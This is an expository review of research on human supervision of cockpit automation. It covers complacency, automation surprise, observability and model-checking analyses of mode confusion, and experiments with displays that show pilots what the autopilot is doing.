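### Complacency and loss of involvement

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, gives the classic account of why supervisors lose touch with automation. Designers automate tasks because they consider people unreliable, yet leave people to do whatever cannot be automated, including watching for the automation to fail and taking over when it does. Operators who rarely control the process by hand lose the skill they will need in an emergency and lack an up-to-date sense of the process's condition. People are also poor at watching, because their attention fades when almost nothing happens. Norman draws on Bainbridge for a related irony, that automation helps most when the work is already light and least when it is heavy.

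In a survey published by the Flight Safety Foundation, a third of the 105 responses to a general question about automation described the decline of traditional flying skills as a significant problem. One pilot wrote that it is hard to catch up when the automation goes wrong, because most pilots "have relaxed too much".

Complacency means that operators check automation less than they should because it has worked well so far. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for attention. In their model, an operator who sees no sign of trouble comes to trust the automation more and gives it less attention, until something contradicts that trust.

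The best evidence comes from an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Forty people tracked a target and managed fuel by hand in a simple flight simulation while automation monitored the system for malfunctions. For some, the automation caught a constant proportion of the malfunctions, and for others its reliability changed every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people with constant automation were much worse at noticing when it missed a malfunction. When monitoring was their only task, people did it well whether or not the reliability varied, and everyone had the same display, so neither a weak display nor a gap in knowledge can easily account for the difference.

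In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton propose nearly the opposite mechanism, in which a person's attentional capacity shrinks when there is little to do and performance suffers as a result. If they are right, operators need more to do, whereas the 1993 experiment suggests removing competing tasks. Both problems could occur on the same flight, with boredom in cruise and overload in the descent.

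Neither account gives much reason to tell pilots to concentrate. Mumaw and colleagues report that sustained attention can decline considerably within 15 minutes, and that stress and fatigue narrow it further. They conclude that urging crews to stay vigilant will not work.

### Is complacency an explanation?

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, object that "complacency" only renames what it is supposed to explain. They add that nothing could prove such an explanation wrong and that people apply it to situations it was never meant for. In a later paper, *The danger of losing situation awareness*, Dekker repeats an example of the circularity from the researcher John Flach. An investigator says a crew lost situation awareness because they were complacent, then cites the loss of situation awareness as evidence that they were complacent.

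Dekker also relies on work by Moray and Inagaki (2000), who pointed out that a missed signal does not prove poor monitoring. An operator who has ten equally important instruments and glances at each once every ten seconds will miss about half of the faults that show for only five seconds. To call this operator complacent, a critic would have to show that a better way of dividing attention was available.

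Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers can measure trust, workload and situation awareness separately from performance, and can test predictions about them. Parasuraman and Manzey accept that researchers have to judge complacency against a standard of optimal attention. This answers the charge of circularity well in the laboratory. The 1993 experimenters set the automation's reliability in advance and predicted who would miss more failures, and the prediction could have been wrong.

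The objection is stronger against accident reports, where investigators often have no measure of how the crew divided its attention and infer complacency from the indication the crew missed. In the laboratory, researchers have not found a strong link between how much operators say they trust automation and how little they check it, although the theory holds that trust causes the neglect. The theory can also treat looking at a display without taking it in as a form of biased attention. If operators count as complacent whether they look at the display or away from it, eye tracking alone cannot refute the theory.

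Another reply, *Broken components versus broken systems*, keeps the idea of situation awareness but argues that systems, not people, lose it. This avoids blaming the pilot for a mismatch between pilot and display, but an airline or manufacturer still has to decide which part of the system to change.

### The Dutch survey

In *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), de Boer and Dekker tested the complacency model against a rival sensemaking model by Rankin, Woltjer and Field. In the sensemaking model, people fit what they see into their current understanding until the mismatch becomes too large, and then rethink. The practical advice based on this model is to prepare crews for surprises, for instance by training them with ambiguous or conflicting information.

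The data came from questionnaires that 200 airline pilots completed, most of them recruited through the Dutch pilots' association, websites and pre-flight briefings. The questionnaire asked about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", and 180 described such an event. In *Automation surprise*, their earlier report on the survey, de Boer and Hurts estimated that a pilot has about three surprises a year, rarely with serious consequences. About 90 per cent of the reported events did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one led to damage.

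De Boer and Dekker compared the two models on three points:

- **Trust.** They took the complacency model to predict a considerable loss of trust after a surprise. Of the 180 pilots, 59 per cent reported no change and 9 per cent a large one, meaning 4 or more on a six-point scale.
- **Discovery.** They took it to predict that an alert or a colleague would usually reveal the problem. But 89 per cent of pilots said they had discovered it themselves.
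- **Cause.** They expected the complacency model to produce answers about too much trust and poor situation awareness, and the sensemaking model answers about lack of knowledge. Pilots could give several causes. They named a system malfunction in 63 per cent of events, a wrong manual input in 24 per cent and lack of system knowledge in 19 per cent.

De Boer and Dekker conclude that the sensemaking model fits well on all three points, but their results favour it much less clearly. Their statistical tests on trust and discovery show only that pilots' answers were not spread evenly over the available options. Neither model predicts an even spread, and a large majority for any answer would have passed the same test.

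The result on trust is the most useful of the three, because it counts against the idea that one surprise usually destroys a pilot's confidence. But Parasuraman and Manzey say only that a single contradiction may reduce trust considerably, and 41 per cent of the pilots did report some loss. The result on discovery follows largely from how the question was asked. Pilots who remember exclaiming at the automation have usually noticed something odd themselves, and the survey could not record events that nobody noticed. A complacent pilot might also discover a problem unaided, but later than an attentive one.

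De Boer and Dekker's result on causes depends on how they interpret "system malfunction". Because aircraft systems are very reliable, they count this answer as a lack of understanding by the pilot. That may often be correct, but a pilot might equally call it a malfunction because the display gave no reason for what the aircraft did, which is Norman's explanation. If these answers are not counted as a lack of understanding, little in the result favours the sensemaking model. Pilots mentioned too much trust 38 times, which De Boer and Dekker report as 12 per cent, a share of all 315 causes given. As a share of the 180 events, it is 21 per cent, slightly more than the 19 per cent for lack of knowledge, which appears to be a share of events already.

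Pilots also rated how often each factor contributes to surprises in general, on a scale from 1 to 6. Lack of knowledge averaged 3.1 and too much trust 2.9, a small difference in the predicted direction. The researchers acknowledge the limits of self-report, including that pilots may prefer to remember having solved a problem themselves. The survey is weak evidence for the sensemaking model and a poor test of the complacency theory, because that theory is mainly about problems people fail to notice.

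### What would separate the explanations

Researchers could test all three explanations by varying pilots' displays, their training and the demands on their attention, one at a time.

| Explanation | Change only this | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | The display | More pilots catch the problem, including busy pilots and those who know little about the mode |
| Knowledge | What pilots learn about the mode beforehand | Pilots look at the same label about as often, but more of those who look act on it |
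| Attention | Competing tasks, or how reliable the automation has been | Pilots with more to do, or with steadier automation, check later and miss more, though they can explain the label afterwards |

More than one of these results could be true. Suppose that half of all pilots look at a label in time, and that 40 per cent of those who look understand it and act. Then 20 per cent catch the problem (0.5 × 0.4). Getting every pilot to look would raise this to 40 per cent, and so would doubling the share who understand and act. Doing both would raise it to 80 per cent. Someone who tried only one remedy could truthfully report that it had doubled the success rate, and easily conclude that it had addressed the real cause.

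The theories also overlap. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley include workload, the automation's reliability and how noticeable its indications are among the influences on monitoring. The last of these is a matter of display design. Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* treats poor mental models and poor information as the two main causes of surprise and argues that each needs its own remedy. Training can make up for a terse label such as VNAV ALT. But if a display kept showing a normal picture after a sensor failed, as the Royal Majesty's chart did, training would not help a pilot who had no other reading to check it against.

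## Can hidden behaviour be found in a design before anyone uses it?

Some displays leave out information that operators could not recover through training or by looking harder. Analysts can sometimes show this from the design alone, without a simulator or pilots. For quantities that vary continuously, such as altitude, they can use a test from control theory. They can check automation that switches between modes with programs from computer science that search through every combination of mode and event.

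### Reconstructing a state from its outputs

In control theory, a system is observable if one can reconstruct its state from its outputs over time. The state is the set of variables that, together with future inputs, determines what the system will do. *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, first defines an unobservable state as one that, whatever the inputs, produces the same outputs as a state in which every variable is zero. One cannot distinguish the two states from their outputs, however long one records them.

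For a linear system there is a simple test. Such a system has the form

rate of change of x = Ax + Bu

y = Cx

where x is the list of state variables, u the inputs and y the measurements. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, B how the inputs change it, and C which variables the instruments measure. If there are n state variables, the analyst stacks the rows of C, CA, CA² and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹. The system is observable if and only if the stack has rank n, meaning that it contains n rows none of which is a combination of the others.

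A simple model of an aircraft has two state variables, altitude and vertical speed. Vertical speed is the rate at which altitude changes, and only the controls change vertical speed, so the rows of the matrix A are (0, 1) and (0, 0).

| Instrument | C | CA | Rank | Observable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter only | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 | Yes |
| Vertical speed indicator only | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 | No |

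Both altitude and vertical speed can be determined from the altimeter. If it reads 10,000 feet and then 10,050 feet three seconds later, the aircraft is climbing at about 1,000 feet per minute. Altitude can never be determined from the vertical speed indicator alone. An aircraft at 5,000 feet and another at 30,000 feet, both climbing at 1,000 feet per minute, give the same reading throughout the climb. Adding up the readings over time shows how far each has climbed, but not its starting altitude.

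The timing of the readings matters too. Dahleh and colleagues analyse a steadily oscillating particle whose position is sampled at regular intervals. If the interval is a whole multiple of half the oscillation period, the samples never reveal the velocity. Suppose an aircraft drifts above and below its assigned altitude in a 20-second cycle. A pilot who looked every ten seconds could see it at its assigned altitude each time, and it would appear to be flying level.

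A busy person may still miss a state that passes the test. A computer can calculate vertical speed from stored altitude readings, but a pilot with only an altimeter would have to remember a reading, judge the time that had passed, look again and do the sum, all while flying the aircraft. This is why cockpits have a vertical speed indicator, even though it is mathematically redundant. The test also assumes that the observer knows the equations and, in general, the inputs. In an airliner, many of those inputs are the automation's own commands. During the Asiana approach at San Francisco, the three pilots could in principle have inferred from the falling airspeed and idling engines that the autothrottle was not holding the speed, but none of them did so in time.

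Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because if a computer with perfect memory could not recover the state from the display, no pilot could either.

### Running the machine and the user's model together

Modes do not fit these equations well, because a mode is either active or not. Degani and Heymann (2002), in *Formal verification of human-automation interaction*, instead describe the automation as a state machine, a list of states with rules for which event leads from one to another. They describe the user's understanding in the same way, drawing on sources such as the training manual. The analyst also has to specify what the display shows and which differences in behaviour matter for the user's task.

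The analyst then runs the two state machines together. Both start in matching states and receive the same events, except that the user's model can respond only to what the user does or sees. The analyst looks for situations where the display is the same but the next behaviour differs in a way that matters to the task, so the user cannot tell from the display what will happen.

For example, an imaginary autopilot has three internal states. It can hold a level altitude, climb with altitude capture armed, or climb with capture off. The aircraft levels off at the altitude the pilot has selected if capture is armed, and keeps climbing if capture is off. The display has only two labels, LEVEL and CLIMB, and according to the manual, a climb ends at the selected altitude. Changing the climb rate turns capture off, but this is not in the manual.

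| Event | Autopilot's internal state | Label | State in the user's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Level | LEVEL | Level |
| Pilot selects a higher altitude | Climb, capture armed | CLIMB | Climb, will level off |
| Pilot changes the climb rate | Climb, capture off | CLIMB | Climb, will level off |
| Aircraft reaches the selected altitude | Climb, capture off | CLIMB | Level |

The mismatch appears in the last row, when the aircraft is already passing its target altitude. The flaw is present one step earlier, when the autopilot enters a state that leads to a different outcome but the label still reads CLIMB.

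Giving each climbing state its own label removes the ambiguity.

| Internal state | Old label | New label | At the selected altitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb, capture armed | CLIMB | CLIMB TO ALT | Levels off |
| Climb, capture off | CLIMB | CLIMB NO LIMIT | Keeps climbing |
| Level | LEVEL | LEVEL | Stays level |

The user's model also needs a third state, so the manual has to change along with the display. Alternatively, the designers could stop the climb-rate control from turning capture off. The aircraft would then never enter the unlimited climb in this sequence, and the pilot would have no extra label to watch for.

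Training could in principle solve the problem with the original design, because the pilot's own action turns capture off. A pilot who knew the rule and remembered changing the climb rate could predict what would happen. But if the autopilot turned capture off by itself, on some condition that the display does not show, two flights could look identical to the pilot up to the selected altitude and differ afterwards, and training would not help. The method can thus settle, for a particular design, part of the dispute over whether to blame the feedback or the training.

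It cannot show that pilots would notice the new label. A switch from CLIMB TO ALT to CLIMB NO LIMIT would be the kind of change that pilots in the eye-tracking studies often missed.

### Rushby's search for a known surprise

The imaginary autopilot is a simplified version of a real case. In a NASA study, 22 airline crews flew two-hour trips in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators, and the researchers recorded five scenarios in which an aircraft strayed from its assigned altitude. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) analyses one of them.

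The crew had clearance to climb from 2,100 to 5,000 feet. The captain set 5,000 on the panel, which armed altitude capture, and set a climb rate of about 2,000 feet per minute. As the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the captain switched to a mode that climbs at a set airspeed. Three seconds later, the autopilot began its capture manoeuvre, which levels the aircraft off smoothly at the set altitude. It changed to a mode called ALT CAP and disarmed the capture setting because the capture was now under way. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical-speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. This took the autopilot out of ALT CAP and back to a plain climb, with capture no longer armed.

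As the aircraft passed through its target altitude, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. The captain was wrong, because altitude capture had armed and then disarmed. The only sign of this on the flight mode annunciator (FMA) was that a window that had shown ALT went blank.

Rushby used Murφ, a model-checking tool from Stanford University, to test whether a computer could find this surprise from a description of the mode logic. Model checking searches every state the system can reach. The program starts from the initial state, applies every possible event, and repeats this from each new state until it finds no more. In every state it checks a condition that should always hold. If the condition fails, the program prints the sequence of events that led there.

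Rushby's description of the autopilot had one variable for the pitch mode, with four possible values, and another for whether capture was armed. It left out the actual altitude, speed and climb rate, and kept only the events of nearing the selected altitude and reaching it. A third variable represented the pilot's understanding, in which capture, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft reaches that altitude or the pilot cancels capture. With four pitch modes and two yes-or-no variables, there were at most 16 combinations (4 × 2 × 2). The condition to check was that the pilot's model has capture on exactly when the autopilot is either armed for capture or already in ALT CAP.

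Murφ found a violation in 0.24 seconds on a desktop computer of the time. The violation required only three events: the pilot arms capture, the aircraft comes near the altitude, and the pilot selects vertical-speed mode. This is the simulator sequence without the irrelevant steps.

Rushby then changed the design and searched again. The first repair came from Leveson and Palmer, who had found the same surprise by examining a formal description by hand.

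| Version of the design | What the search found |
|---|---|
| Original | Selecting a climb mode during the capture manoeuvre cancels the level-off |
| Capture stays armed until the autopilot enters altitude hold | Selecting altitude hold on the way up disarms capture, though the pilot's model still has it armed |
| Altitude hold suspends capture without disarming it | Pressing the capture button during the manoeuvre appears to cancel the capture, but the aircraft levels off anyway |
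| The capture button has no effect during the manoeuvre | No violation, after a search of 7 states |

The two intermediate results are better evidence for the method than the original surprise, which was already known. Rushby could therefore choose a model of the pilot that was likely to expose it. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might disturb something else, but they had not reported the problem with altitude hold, which the program found at once. However, both problems were in a design on paper, and Rushby did not know whether it matched the real autopilot in detail, so the exercise does not show that MD-88 pilots would ever have encountered them.

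Each search took at most a quarter of a second and covered at most 14 states, few enough for a patient person to check by hand. Rushby's case for using a computer rests on larger systems, and on experience with computer hardware and communication protocols, where searches of tens of millions of states were already routine. Rushby argues that in those fields a complete search of a simplified model generally finds more faults than partial testing of the real system. Simulator trials, by contrast, use real pilots but cover few flights. If the captain had turned the wheel four seconds earlier, before the capture manoeuvre began, the aircraft would presumably have levelled off and the researchers would have missed the problem.

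The search does not show how likely a surprise is. The description leaves out time, so the search treats a sequence that requires bad luck within a few seconds the same as one that could happen on every flight. The description also permits physically impossible sequences, such as arriving at an altitude before coming near it. Rushby accepts this because a design that passes with the impossible sequences included will also pass without them. These sequences occasionally cause false alarms, which the analyst can remove by adding detail to the description.

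### A forgetful pilot and a light

Rushby also modelled a pilot with a poor memory by adding an event that could, at any moment, reverse the pilot's belief about whether capture was armed. The search found many violations. Rushby then added a light that is on whenever capture is armed, and had the pilot check it before every action. He required the pilot's model to be right only after the pilot had done something, since that is when a wrong prediction matters most. With these changes, the repaired design passed.

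This is a useful way to find out whether a display contains enough information for someone who relies on it completely. But the MD-88 already had something close to Rushby's light, a window that showed ALT while capture was armed. The window went blank a tenth of a second before the captain turned the wheel. In the model, the pilot checks the light and acts on it in the same instant, whereas a real pilot would have been acting on the old indication. After turning the wheel, the captain had at least 13 seconds to notice the blank window before the aircraft reached 5,000 feet, and did not. The model does not represent this, because its pilot checks the light only before acting.

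Rushby says that the approach does not cover excessive demands on attention or the difficulty of recalling the right mental model. He sees it as an addition to experiments with people. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby later combined an exhaustive search with simulation to use the advantages of each early in a design (*Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, 2013).

The pilot's model can also come from an instruction manual. Rushby suggests writing the manual as a state machine and comparing it with the system it describes, which would have exposed the missing rule in the imaginary autopilot. An airline could compare a model of one aircraft with the behaviour of another, for example an A320 with an A340, to find out what pilots changing types need to unlearn. If even the simplest adequate model has a great many states, the automation may be too complicated for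 anyone to supervise reliably.

Byrnes and Sturton (2019) applied the same kind of search to cars in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*. They looked for two kinds of ambiguity. In system ambiguity, engineers could follow the same specification and build cars that behave differently. In interface ambiguity, the car does not make its internal state clear to the driver. They found 23 transitions with system ambiguity and 52 that broke at least one of their rules for interfaces. The 23 came from three underlying ambiguities, so counting transitions overstates the number of separate faults, and a designer could remove all 23 by correcting three passages of the specification.

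### Computing what an interface has to show

An analyst can work out what a display has to contain from the machine itself, instead of checking a finished display. For a state machine, one way is to start with as few labels as possible and add more only when necessary. In the climb example, the pilot must at least be able to tell climbing from level flight, so the analyst begins with two groups of states. On arrival at the selected altitude, one of the climbing states leads to level flight and the other does not, so the analyst splits that group. The analyst repeats the check until all the states in each group respond to each event in the same way, then gives each group its own label.

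The result depends on what the task requires. Suppose the autopilot can climb at either a set vertical speed or a set airspeed, and levels off correctly in both cases. One label is enough if the pilot only has to stop at the right altitude, but the two kinds of climb need separate labels if the pilot also has to keep the aircraft from slowing down too much. An analyst who defines the task too narrowly will approve a label like VNAV, which doesn't show whether the aircraft is in a path descent or a speed descent.

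Vinod, Thorpe and colleagues (2020), in *Trust-Based User-Interface Design for Human-Automation Systems*, treat the same problem for continuous variables, using a modified form of the control-theory test. They start with a set of measurements that a display could show and look for the smallest selection that is sufficient for the task. To judge a selection S, they calculate its user information index:

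Γ(S) = rank of the stack of rows s, sA, sA², … for every measurement s in S

The stack includes each displayed measurement and its successive rates of change, stopping before the one that the inputs affect directly. The index is the number of independent dimensions of the state that the user can reconstruct and predict. A selection contains enough for the task if adding the measurements that define the task would not raise the index:

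Γ(S) = Γ(S together with the task measurements)

In the two-variable aircraft, an altimeter has an index of 2 and a vertical speed indicator has an index of 1. The altimeter alone is enough for staying above a minimum altitude, but the vertical speed indicator alone is not, because adding altitude would raise the index from 1 to 2.

Vinod and colleagues also require the index to reach a minimum that rises as trust falls, so that users who trust the automation less get more information. They focus on users who trust too little. The rule looks doubtful for users who trust too much, because it requires the least information for the people who, according to the complacency theory, already check the automation least.

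The method rests on several assumptions:

- **The user.** The user can reconstruct every displayed value, its rates of change and any linear combination of them.
- **The automation.** It is correctly designed and follows the course that the user has set.
- **The model.** The system is linear and the designer knows its equations.
- **The presentation.** Someone else will arrange the information in a form that people can use, since the index concerns only its content.

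The assumption about the user is the most demanding, as the paper's illustration shows. A robot moves along a line, and its supervisor has to keep it above a minimum speed. The index is 3 for a display of position alone, 2 for speed alone and 1 for acceleration alone. Acceleration alone is not enough, because the supervisor cannot work out the speed from it without knowing the starting speed. Either position or speed alone is enough. But if the supervisor's distrust raises the required index to 3, speed alone no longer qualifies, and the smallest acceptable display is position alone. A real supervisor who had begun to doubt the robot would be unlikely to want to lose the speed reading.

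Vinod and colleagues also applied the method to a standard model of a power grid with 54 generators and 108 state variables. The operator's task was to maintain the flow of power to one substation. When the grid was working normally and the operator trusted the automation, the display needed only the measurements that defined the task, which implies 17 generators. When every other generator was out of service, the program dropped two of those measurements because the operator could infer them from the rest through the dynamics of the network. An operator with no trust in the automation would need 28 measurements in that situation, and all 54 in normal operation.

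Most of the calculations took less than ten seconds, but some for the damaged grid took about 27 hours. Checking every combination without the study's shortcuts would have been infeasible. The study shows that designers can do the computation for a large system, but it did not involve any grid operators. Few people could work out in their heads two missing generators from the readings of the others, so a designer might do better to have a computer make the inference and display it.

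An analysis that assumes the automation is correctly designed misses some of the worst surprises. Operators also need the display to detect when the automation is not doing what it should, and a selection of information that is sufficient when everything works may be useless for that.

### How good are the models?

All of these methods give results about a model of the system. According to Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu's *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, formal verification can prove that an "appropriately scaled model" of a system does or does not have some desirable property. Whether that result holds for the real system depends on how well the model matches it.

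Model checking is good at tracing the effects of a failure that the analyst has included in the model, but it cannot identify failures that nobody thought to include. For example, a model of the Royal Majesty's chart that assumed a working satellite signal would have contained no hidden state. If the model had included a possible loss of signal, the analyst would have found that the chart looked the same under two different ways of estimating the ship's position.

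The number of possible states can also be a problem. If a machine's state is the full set of its active modes, as Degani and colleagues describe it, each added component multiplies the number of possible states. Ten components with four modes each have about a million combinations (4¹⁰), well within reach of the searches Rushby describes, but twenty have about a trillion. Analysts reduce the number by leaving out details that do not affect the question, as Rushby did when he reduced altitude to "near" and "arrived". If they misjudge which details matter, the search can miss behaviour that would surprise an operator.

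The user's model is harder to justify than the automation's, because engineers have no specification to consult for what a pilot believes. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, conclude that extracting an accurate mental model from an operator remains difficult. They describe one proposal to build the model from questionnaires and refine it until it is the smallest one that is safe to use. However, pilots would not all give the same answers, and many of those Mauro and colleagues questioned explained surprises wrongly. If the analyst assumes that the pilot understands the automation perfectly, the search will miss the surprises that ordinary pilots have, but assuming a very naive pilot will produce reports of problems that training has already dealt with.

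Rushby answers that the aim is to find error-prone designs, not to describe anyone's mind. A design that violates a natural expectation is worth re-examining even if some pilots understand how it actually behaves. This is a good reason to take a reported surprise seriously. It gives much less support to a result that reports no surprises, which means only that the design would not surprise the particular user the analyst imagined. Wang and Pinto also found that few formal models can handle uncertainty, so an analyst with a list of 52 suspect transitions would usually get no help from the method in deciding which ones are likely to surprise people.

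Researchers have recently tried to learn the user's model instead of assuming it. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, start with a driver simulated in ACT-R, a program based on psychological theories of perception, memory and decision. A learning algorithm gives the simulated driver sequences of inputs, records the responses and builds a state machine that reproduces them. It then tests the state machine on further random sequences and corrects it wherever its responses differ from the simulated driver's. Another program models the driving as a game and searches for a strategy that keeps the automation safe whatever the driver in the state machine does. If no such strategy exists, the designers must either learn more about the driver or give the automation more control.

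The demonstration used a simplified driving scenario and did not yet include the full cycle of corrections. The state machine can only approximate the simulated driver, because ACT-R can produce behaviour too complex for any finite list of states. The simulated driver also only approximates a real one, so a guarantee about the state machine may not hold for a real driver.

Automation trained on data rather than programmed with explicit rules creates the same difficulty on the machine's side. A neural network may have no compact list of modes, only a very large number of continuously varying quantities. Hajnorouzi and colleagues compare their approximation with the finite-state models that other researchers have extracted from recurrent neural networks, a type that carries information forward from one step to the next. An analyst could search such a model for hidden states in the usual way,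 but if the search found none, that result would apply to the extracted model and not necessarily to the network.

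## Which displays let operators see what automation is doing and will do next?

Pilots tell which mode an airliner's automation is in mostly by reading a text label. Even if analysts have shown that each label stands for only one behaviour, the pilot still has to notice when the label changes and remember what it means.

A Boeing 777 pilot may need several steps to find out whether the automation is controlling the airspeed, according to *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot's Monitoring Performance* (Li, Horn and colleagues, 2020). The pilot first reads the autothrottle label. SPD means the autothrottle is holding the speed. HOLD or THR means it is engaged but not holding the speed, so the pilot has to read the pitch label to see whether the autopilot is controlling the speed by raising or lowering the nose. Then the pilot has to check that the autopilot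 is on.

Mode changes are hard to notice because the display highlights them only briefly. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) quotes FAA guidance that suggests boxing and flashing a newly active mode for about ten seconds. Pilots in the Björklund study often looked at the new mode later than that or not at all.

### Events, predictions and patterns

Christoffersen and Woods want automation to be observable. To achieve this, Woods and colleagues ask for feedback that is event-based, highlighting changes as well as the current state; future-oriented, so that people can anticipate what is coming; and pattern-based, so that people can spot something abnormal at a glance without piecing it together from separate readings.

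The 737-300's reversion from vertical-speed mode to level change shows what each would involve. In the earlier example, the engines cannot sustain the selected climb, so the airspeed falls by three-quarters of a knot per second until the automation changes mode.

An event-based indication could keep the old mode on the display next to the new one, with the reason for the change, until a pilot acknowledged it. A pilot who looked half a minute late could still learn what had happened. The display could also mark when the speed first began to fall, which happens well before the mode change.

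A designer could add a countdown to show when the reversion will happen. If the speed is 30 knots above the limit and falling by 0.75 knots per second, the reversion is 40 seconds away, which leaves the pilot time to select a gentler climb. The FAA guidance contains a similar idea, which some specialists call "bark before bite". An alert sounds when the autopilot is nearly unable to correct for a problem such as ice or a fuel imbalance, so that the pilot can take over before it disconnects.

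With a countdown, the pilot still has to read a number. A pattern-based indication could instead show the selected climb as one line and the climb the aircraft will achieve as another. If the lines separate, the pilot can see where the climb will fall short without comparing the selected rate, airspeed and engine power.

### A side view of the path

*Development and Evaluation of a Prototype Electronic Vertical Situation Display* (Vakil, 1996) describes a display much like this. Pilots already had a map showing the route from above, but no equivalent for climbs and descents. The modes for climbs and descents are more complicated because the pitch of the nose and the thrust of the engines both affect height and speed.

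Vakil's display shows the flight from the side. A magenta line shows the programmed path, and a green line shows the path the aircraft will follow if the automation continues as it is. Circles on the green line mark future mode changes. Green circles mark programmed changes, and yellow circles mark changes that protect the aircraft. If the engines cannot sustain a vertical-speed climb, the green line bends at a yellow circle with the name of the next mode above it.

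Eight airline pilots tested the display by monitoring simulated flights with and without it while an experimenter flew. They pressed a button and spoke up when they noticed a problem, and they also had a side task to keep them busy. Nothing went wrong in a third of the flights.

In one scenario, the ground transmitter for the glideslope failed during a low approach. The autopilot switched to vertical-speed mode and kept the same descent rate, which would have brought the aircraft down short of the runway. Pilots reacted about 17 seconds sooner on average with the side view, but this difference was significant only at the 80 per cent confidence level, below the usual 95. One pilot noticed the new mode and called for a go-around without realising where the aircraft was heading.

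Overall, pilots understood the problems significantly better with the side view. It improved their performance in some scenarios, but not in those where another display already showed the relevant information explicitly. This suggests that the side view helped by supplying missing information, not simply by making pilots more alert.

*Staying Ahead of the Automation* (Prevot and Palmer, 2000) describes a similar display, developed at NASA for crews using the flight management system (FMS) near airports. In *Vertical Navigation Displays*, Oman, Kendra and colleagues had 16 pilots fly simulated approaches with four display formats. One showed vertical guidance on a map, one on a map with a side view, and one in numbers, while the fourth gave none. Pilots followed the descent path more accurately with vertical guidance. Since one of the guidance formats was numeric, some of the benefit probably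 came from the information itself, and a drawing may not always be necessary. However, following a path accurately is different from understanding what an autopilot will do.

### Labels that name the behaviour

Changing the words on the labels is a smaller step than adding a display. Feary, McCrobie and colleagues (1998), in *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding*, tried this on the MD-11. The labels PITCH and IDLE together mean that the nose controls the speed and the engines are at idle. The aircraft shows this pair for more than three different behaviours, including these two:

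| | Late descent | Descent overspeed |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | The aircraft had to fly past the point where it should have started down | The planned path is too steep |
| What the automation does | Descends at a higher speed to get back to the path quickly | Holds the planned speed until the path becomes shallower |
| Existing labels | PITCH, IDLE | PITCH, IDLE |
| Speed target in the example | 355 knots | 340 knots |
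| New label | LATE DESCENT | DESCENT OVERSPEED |

With the existing labels, the crew can tell the two apart only by the speed target. The difference matters because they are more likely to miss an altitude restriction in a late descent.

Twenty-seven MD-11 pilots flew a simulated trip from Portland to Seattle. One group used the existing labels without extra training. A second group used the same labels after taking a laptop course on vertical guidance the night before. The third took the course with the new labels and then flew with them. The researchers stopped the simulator at eight points and asked what the aircraft was doing, what it would do after a given change, and which labels would then appear. Pilots who took the course with the existing labels did better than those without it, and those who trained and flew with the new labels did best.

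The two trained groups took almost the same course but used different displays, which is close to the comparison missing from the 747-400 study. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that wording matters, although the groups differed significantly in experience, which weakens it. Predicting one behaviour name may also have been easier than predicting a pair of control modes. No group used the new labels without the course, so the experiment does not show how much the labels would help pilots with ordinary training.

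Rosenkrans describes a Boeing proposal with seven modes, which have plain labels such as CLIMB and LEFT TURN. A typical airliner has about 25 modes, so pilots would have fewer rules to learn. But a plain label can still leave out something important. The CLIMB label on the imaginary autopilot in the previous section did not show whether the aircraft would level off.

### Marking what the automation controls

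Li and colleagues kept the existing labels and added a green border around the airspeed, altitude or heading whenever the automation was controlling it. Pilots already look at these values often.

Twenty participants with 40 to 11,000 hours of flying experience wore an eye tracker and watched a recorded Boeing 777 approach with unexpected mode changes. They saw it with and without the borders, and called out changes in label, speed and altitude. On average they called out 4.8 mode changes with the borders and 3.5 without. With the borders, their fixations were also shorter (0.39 seconds compared with 0.46), and they rated the task as less mentally demanding.

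The participants knew to watch for label changes and had no aircraft to fly. The researchers were more interested in whether participants noticed a change than whether they understood it. The experiment therefore shows that borders help people detect changes, but it doesn't show whether borders help them predict what the aircraft will do.

The Asiana crash shows a possible weakness of the design. No automation was controlling the airspeed, so the display would have shown the airspeed without a border, and the crew would have had to notice that the border was missing, as with the lost glideslope. A designer could add a warning colour to any value the automation is not controlling, but pilots who had chosen to fly by hand would see the warning constantly.

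### Signals for the skin and the edge of vision

All these displays depend on the pilot looking at them. Sklar and Sarter (1999) tested a small device that vibrates on the wrist, which pilots can notice without looking. They divided 21 flight instructors into three groups, which received the usual visual labels, vibrations, or both. The instructors flew a desktop simulator and had to report uncommanded mode changes. Vibrations on the inner and outer wrist signaled different kinds of change.

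According to Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000), pilots with only the visual labels noticed 83 per cent of the changes, while the other two groups noticed nearly all. Pilots with vibrations usually responded about a second sooner, and in one case took two seconds instead of five. Sarter adds in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* that the advantage was greatest when pilots were busiest. Pilots with vibrations were also no worse at following the flight path or spotting traffic, she reports.

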